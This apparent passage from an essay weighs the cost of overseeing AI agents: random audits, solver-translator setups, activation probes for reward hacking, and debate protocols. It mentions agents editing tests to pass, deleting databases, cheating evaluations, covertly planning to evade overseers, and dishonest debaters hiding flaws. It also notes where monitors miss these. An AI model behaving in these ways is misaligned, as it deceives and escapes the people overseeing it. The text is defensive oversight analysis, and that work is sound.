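A developer can also check a random sample of what a model does. If it audits each step with probability r, and the model takes k faulty steps, then

chance of sampling at least one faulty step = 1 − (1 − r)^k

Auditing 10% of steps samples at least one of 20 faulty steps 88% of the time.

| Faulty steps | 1% of steps audited | 10% audited | 25% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 25% |
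| 5 | 5% | 41% | 76% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | 99.7% |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every faulty step it sees. If it recognizes only half of them, the 88% falls to 64%. Audits are good at finding repeated faults, such as an agent regularly editing tests to make them pass, but poor at catching a single one, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. An audit after the deletion also can't restore the data.

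Auditing isn't always cheaper than staged monitoring. Auditing 10% of steps adds 10% to the bill if auditing a step costs as much as producing it, and 30% if it costs three times as much. A developer that mainly wants to know how a model usually behaves can save money by auditing only a small share of tasks.

Audits are useful for finding out what a cheap detector misses. Suppose a developer investigates 3,000 randomly chosen tasks that the detector passed as harmless, and finds nothing. If the investigator is reliable, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks contain serious misbehavior. If the model does a million tasks and each investigation costs three times as much as a task, the audit adds 0.9% to the cost of the tasks. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take 30,000 investigations, which adds 9%. For rare dangers, it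 is cheaper to plant some misbehavior and see whether the monitors catch it. OpenAI audits its internal traffic and also tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

### Separating the solver from the translator

To avoid the legibility tax, Kim and Lee train a solver only to be correct. They then leave it unchanged while they train a translator to restate each solution in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. The solver loses no accuracy because it never trains for legibility, and if the translator works perfectly, the legibility tax is zero.

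The developer instead pays to generate a translation of the solution. A translator as large as the solver, writing a translation as long as the original, would double the cost of each translated solution. But a developer needs a translation only when someone wants to check the solution. If people check 5% of solutions, translation adds 5% to the total cost, and a translator a quarter of the size would reduce that to about 1.3%.

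The translator writes a new argument for an answer the solver has already reached. That's fine for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how the solver found the answer. It's less useful when an agent has chosen a supplier, because a good translator could write a sensible justification even if the agent made the choice for another reason. The method is therefore closer to checking results than to checking the process behind them. Kirchner and colleagues had warned that checkability may not capture everything people want from legibility.

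### Monitors that read internal activity

Probes would be worth having even if they added more overhead, because they don't depend on what a model writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, which are used to study what happens inside a model, so it has an interest in the result. It treats the Hugging Face attack as an extreme case of reward hacking, because the agents were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. A probe like Goodfire's might therefore have helped, though nobody has shown this.

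A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking a model whether a text contains a problem is a reasonable starting point when computing power isn't limited, but that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. Developers have plenty of examples of reward hacking but far fewer of a model secretly planning to get around its overseers. A probe trained on staged examples of such planning might learn to detect signs of staging rather than the planning itself.

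Anthropic has moved its own research in this direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team, which used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, now gives more attention to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so the trend affects Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

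Lindsey's team is making progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider the monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A developer could reasonably add them today, since they add so little overhead, but giving up readable reasoning because it had them would be a large risk.

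### Retrofitting a system of arguing copies

Suppose a developer builds a system in which four copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, for three rounds in all, and then vote. The developer wanted only accuracy, so it didn't include a separate judge, an opponent with a reason to attack the winning answer, or steps small enough for anyone to check. Nobody monitors the messages, and the system deletes them after the vote.

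The system writes 12 answers for every question. Running several copies is the most expensive part of a debate, but the developer already pays for it to get better answers, so it doesn't count as an oversight cost. The table gives the rough cost of adding the missing checks to every question, as a share of the system's current cost.

| Missing check | Retrofit | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| A record | Save every message | Almost nothing |
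| Monitoring | Staged monitoring of all messages | 7% |
| Audits | Review 10% of messages, at the cost of writing them | 10% |
| An opponent | One copy attacks the final answer and another defends it | 17% |
| Checkable steps | A translator restates the final answer | 8% |
| A judge | A small model decides who won | 1% |

Together these add about 43%, which most developers would refuse. If the developer monitors everything but uses the audits, opponent, translator and judge on only one question in 20, the total falls to about 9%. It should choose some of those questions at random and others because the monitor flagged them or because a wrong answer would do a lot of damage.

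The table leaves out training. Copies that share a reward for the right answer have little incentive to expose a flaw that wouldn't change the vote, and copies of the same model probably miss many of the same flaws. Telling one copy to attack the answer takes almost no work, but training it to find flaws that the others missed could take a lot.

A human judge would cost more than any of the models. If a person earns $60 an hour and spends five minutes on a question, each judgment costs $5. In a system that spends 50 cents on computing per question, having a person judge 1% of questions would raise the total cost by 10%.

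The most useful results here come from the theory of debate. The original debate proposal assumed that the two debating models had unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) studied models with realistic limits on their computing power and a judge with far less. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a constant number of human judgments is enough for a debate to verify any computation the models can feasibly carry out, however long it is.

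Suppose properly checking a long report would take 10,000 human judgments of a minute each, or about 167 hours. In a simplified version of the scheme, one model writes out all 10,000 steps and their results. An opposing model names a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. If the step is right, the first model wins. The person spends about a minute instead of 167 hours, and would spend no longer on a report with a million steps.

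The theorem reduces the work of judging but not the work of arguing. One model still has to write out its full reasoning in language that a careful person could in principle check from start to finish, and the opponent has to be able to find the mistake. Copies built for accuracy may exchange only short conclusions. If the full reasoning is five times as long as those conclusions, writing it out could raise the cost of running the system by up to 400%, or up to 20% if the developer asked for it on one question in 20. The proof also takes the person's judgment of a single step as given, so if people are reliably wrong about some kind of step, debate won't correct them.

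A more serious difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. The opponent may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to name the faulty step, in which case the short check never begins. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed another format, prover-estimator debate, to avoid this problem.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent, so it needs one prover rather than two. It extends interactive proofs, an older branch of computer science in which a weak checker asks a powerful prover a series of questions that the prover can't keep answering convincingly if its claim is false. The paper develops versions for computations that depend on outside judgments, such as a person's. In the example, this could save part of the 17% that the developer would spend on an attack and a defense. Like doubly-efficient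 debate, it is a mathematical result. It proves that an efficient check exists but doesn't show what it would cost to train a language model to take part in one.

### Where the strategy could fail

A monitor that sacrifices less market share can displace a more thorough one. Suppose a thorough monitor is worth 6 points to a firm but loses it 5.6 points of market share, so the firm keeps it for a net gain of 0.4. Then someone invents a monitor that catches half as much, is worth 3 points and loses the firm only 1. The weaker monitor gives a net gain of 2 points, so the firm switches. Oversight now sacrifices less market share and is more widely acceptable, but this firm's model is less safe than before. A legal minimum for how much a monitor must catch would prevent this.

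Costs may also rise as models improve. An investigator has to understand the work it is judging, and a more capable agent does longer and less familiar work. If the detector in the earlier example had to flag 6% of cases for investigation instead of 2%, and each investigation cost four times as much as the work instead of three, the overhead would rise from 7% to 25%. By contrast, the cost of Anthropic's filters fell steeply while its models improved, but those filters screened for the same kind of content throughout. Costs will probably fall fastest for dangers that developers can already describe, and start high for each new one.

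Engineering time is a smaller problem for a large developer than for a small one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors. If each had spent three months on it, at a full cost of $1 million a year per person, the work would have cost about $7 million. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on running models would recover that by reducing its overhead by less than one percentage point. A company that spends $10 million a year never would, unless it could copy a published method. Some of the work also recurs, because a probe reads the internal numbers of one model and the developer has to train a new probe for the next model. In a competitive market, the weeks engineers spend on this may matter more than the money.

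None of these methods can recover reasoning that a model never wrote down. A translator can only work from a written solution, an auditor can only sample recorded steps, and doubly-efficient debate requires a full written argument. Probes come closest, because a developer that has kept both the model and the text of a task can run the text through the model again, reproduce its internal activity and look for signals missed the first time, even if the model has recurrent depth. But a signal that something was wrong is much less informative than a written plan, which investigators need if they want to know why an agent broke into a company's computers. These methods reduce the overhead of checking a model that still writes out its reasoning, but they don't reduce what a developer gives up by rejecting a more efficient design that writes less. A developer could therefore adopt every check described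 here and still choose that design.
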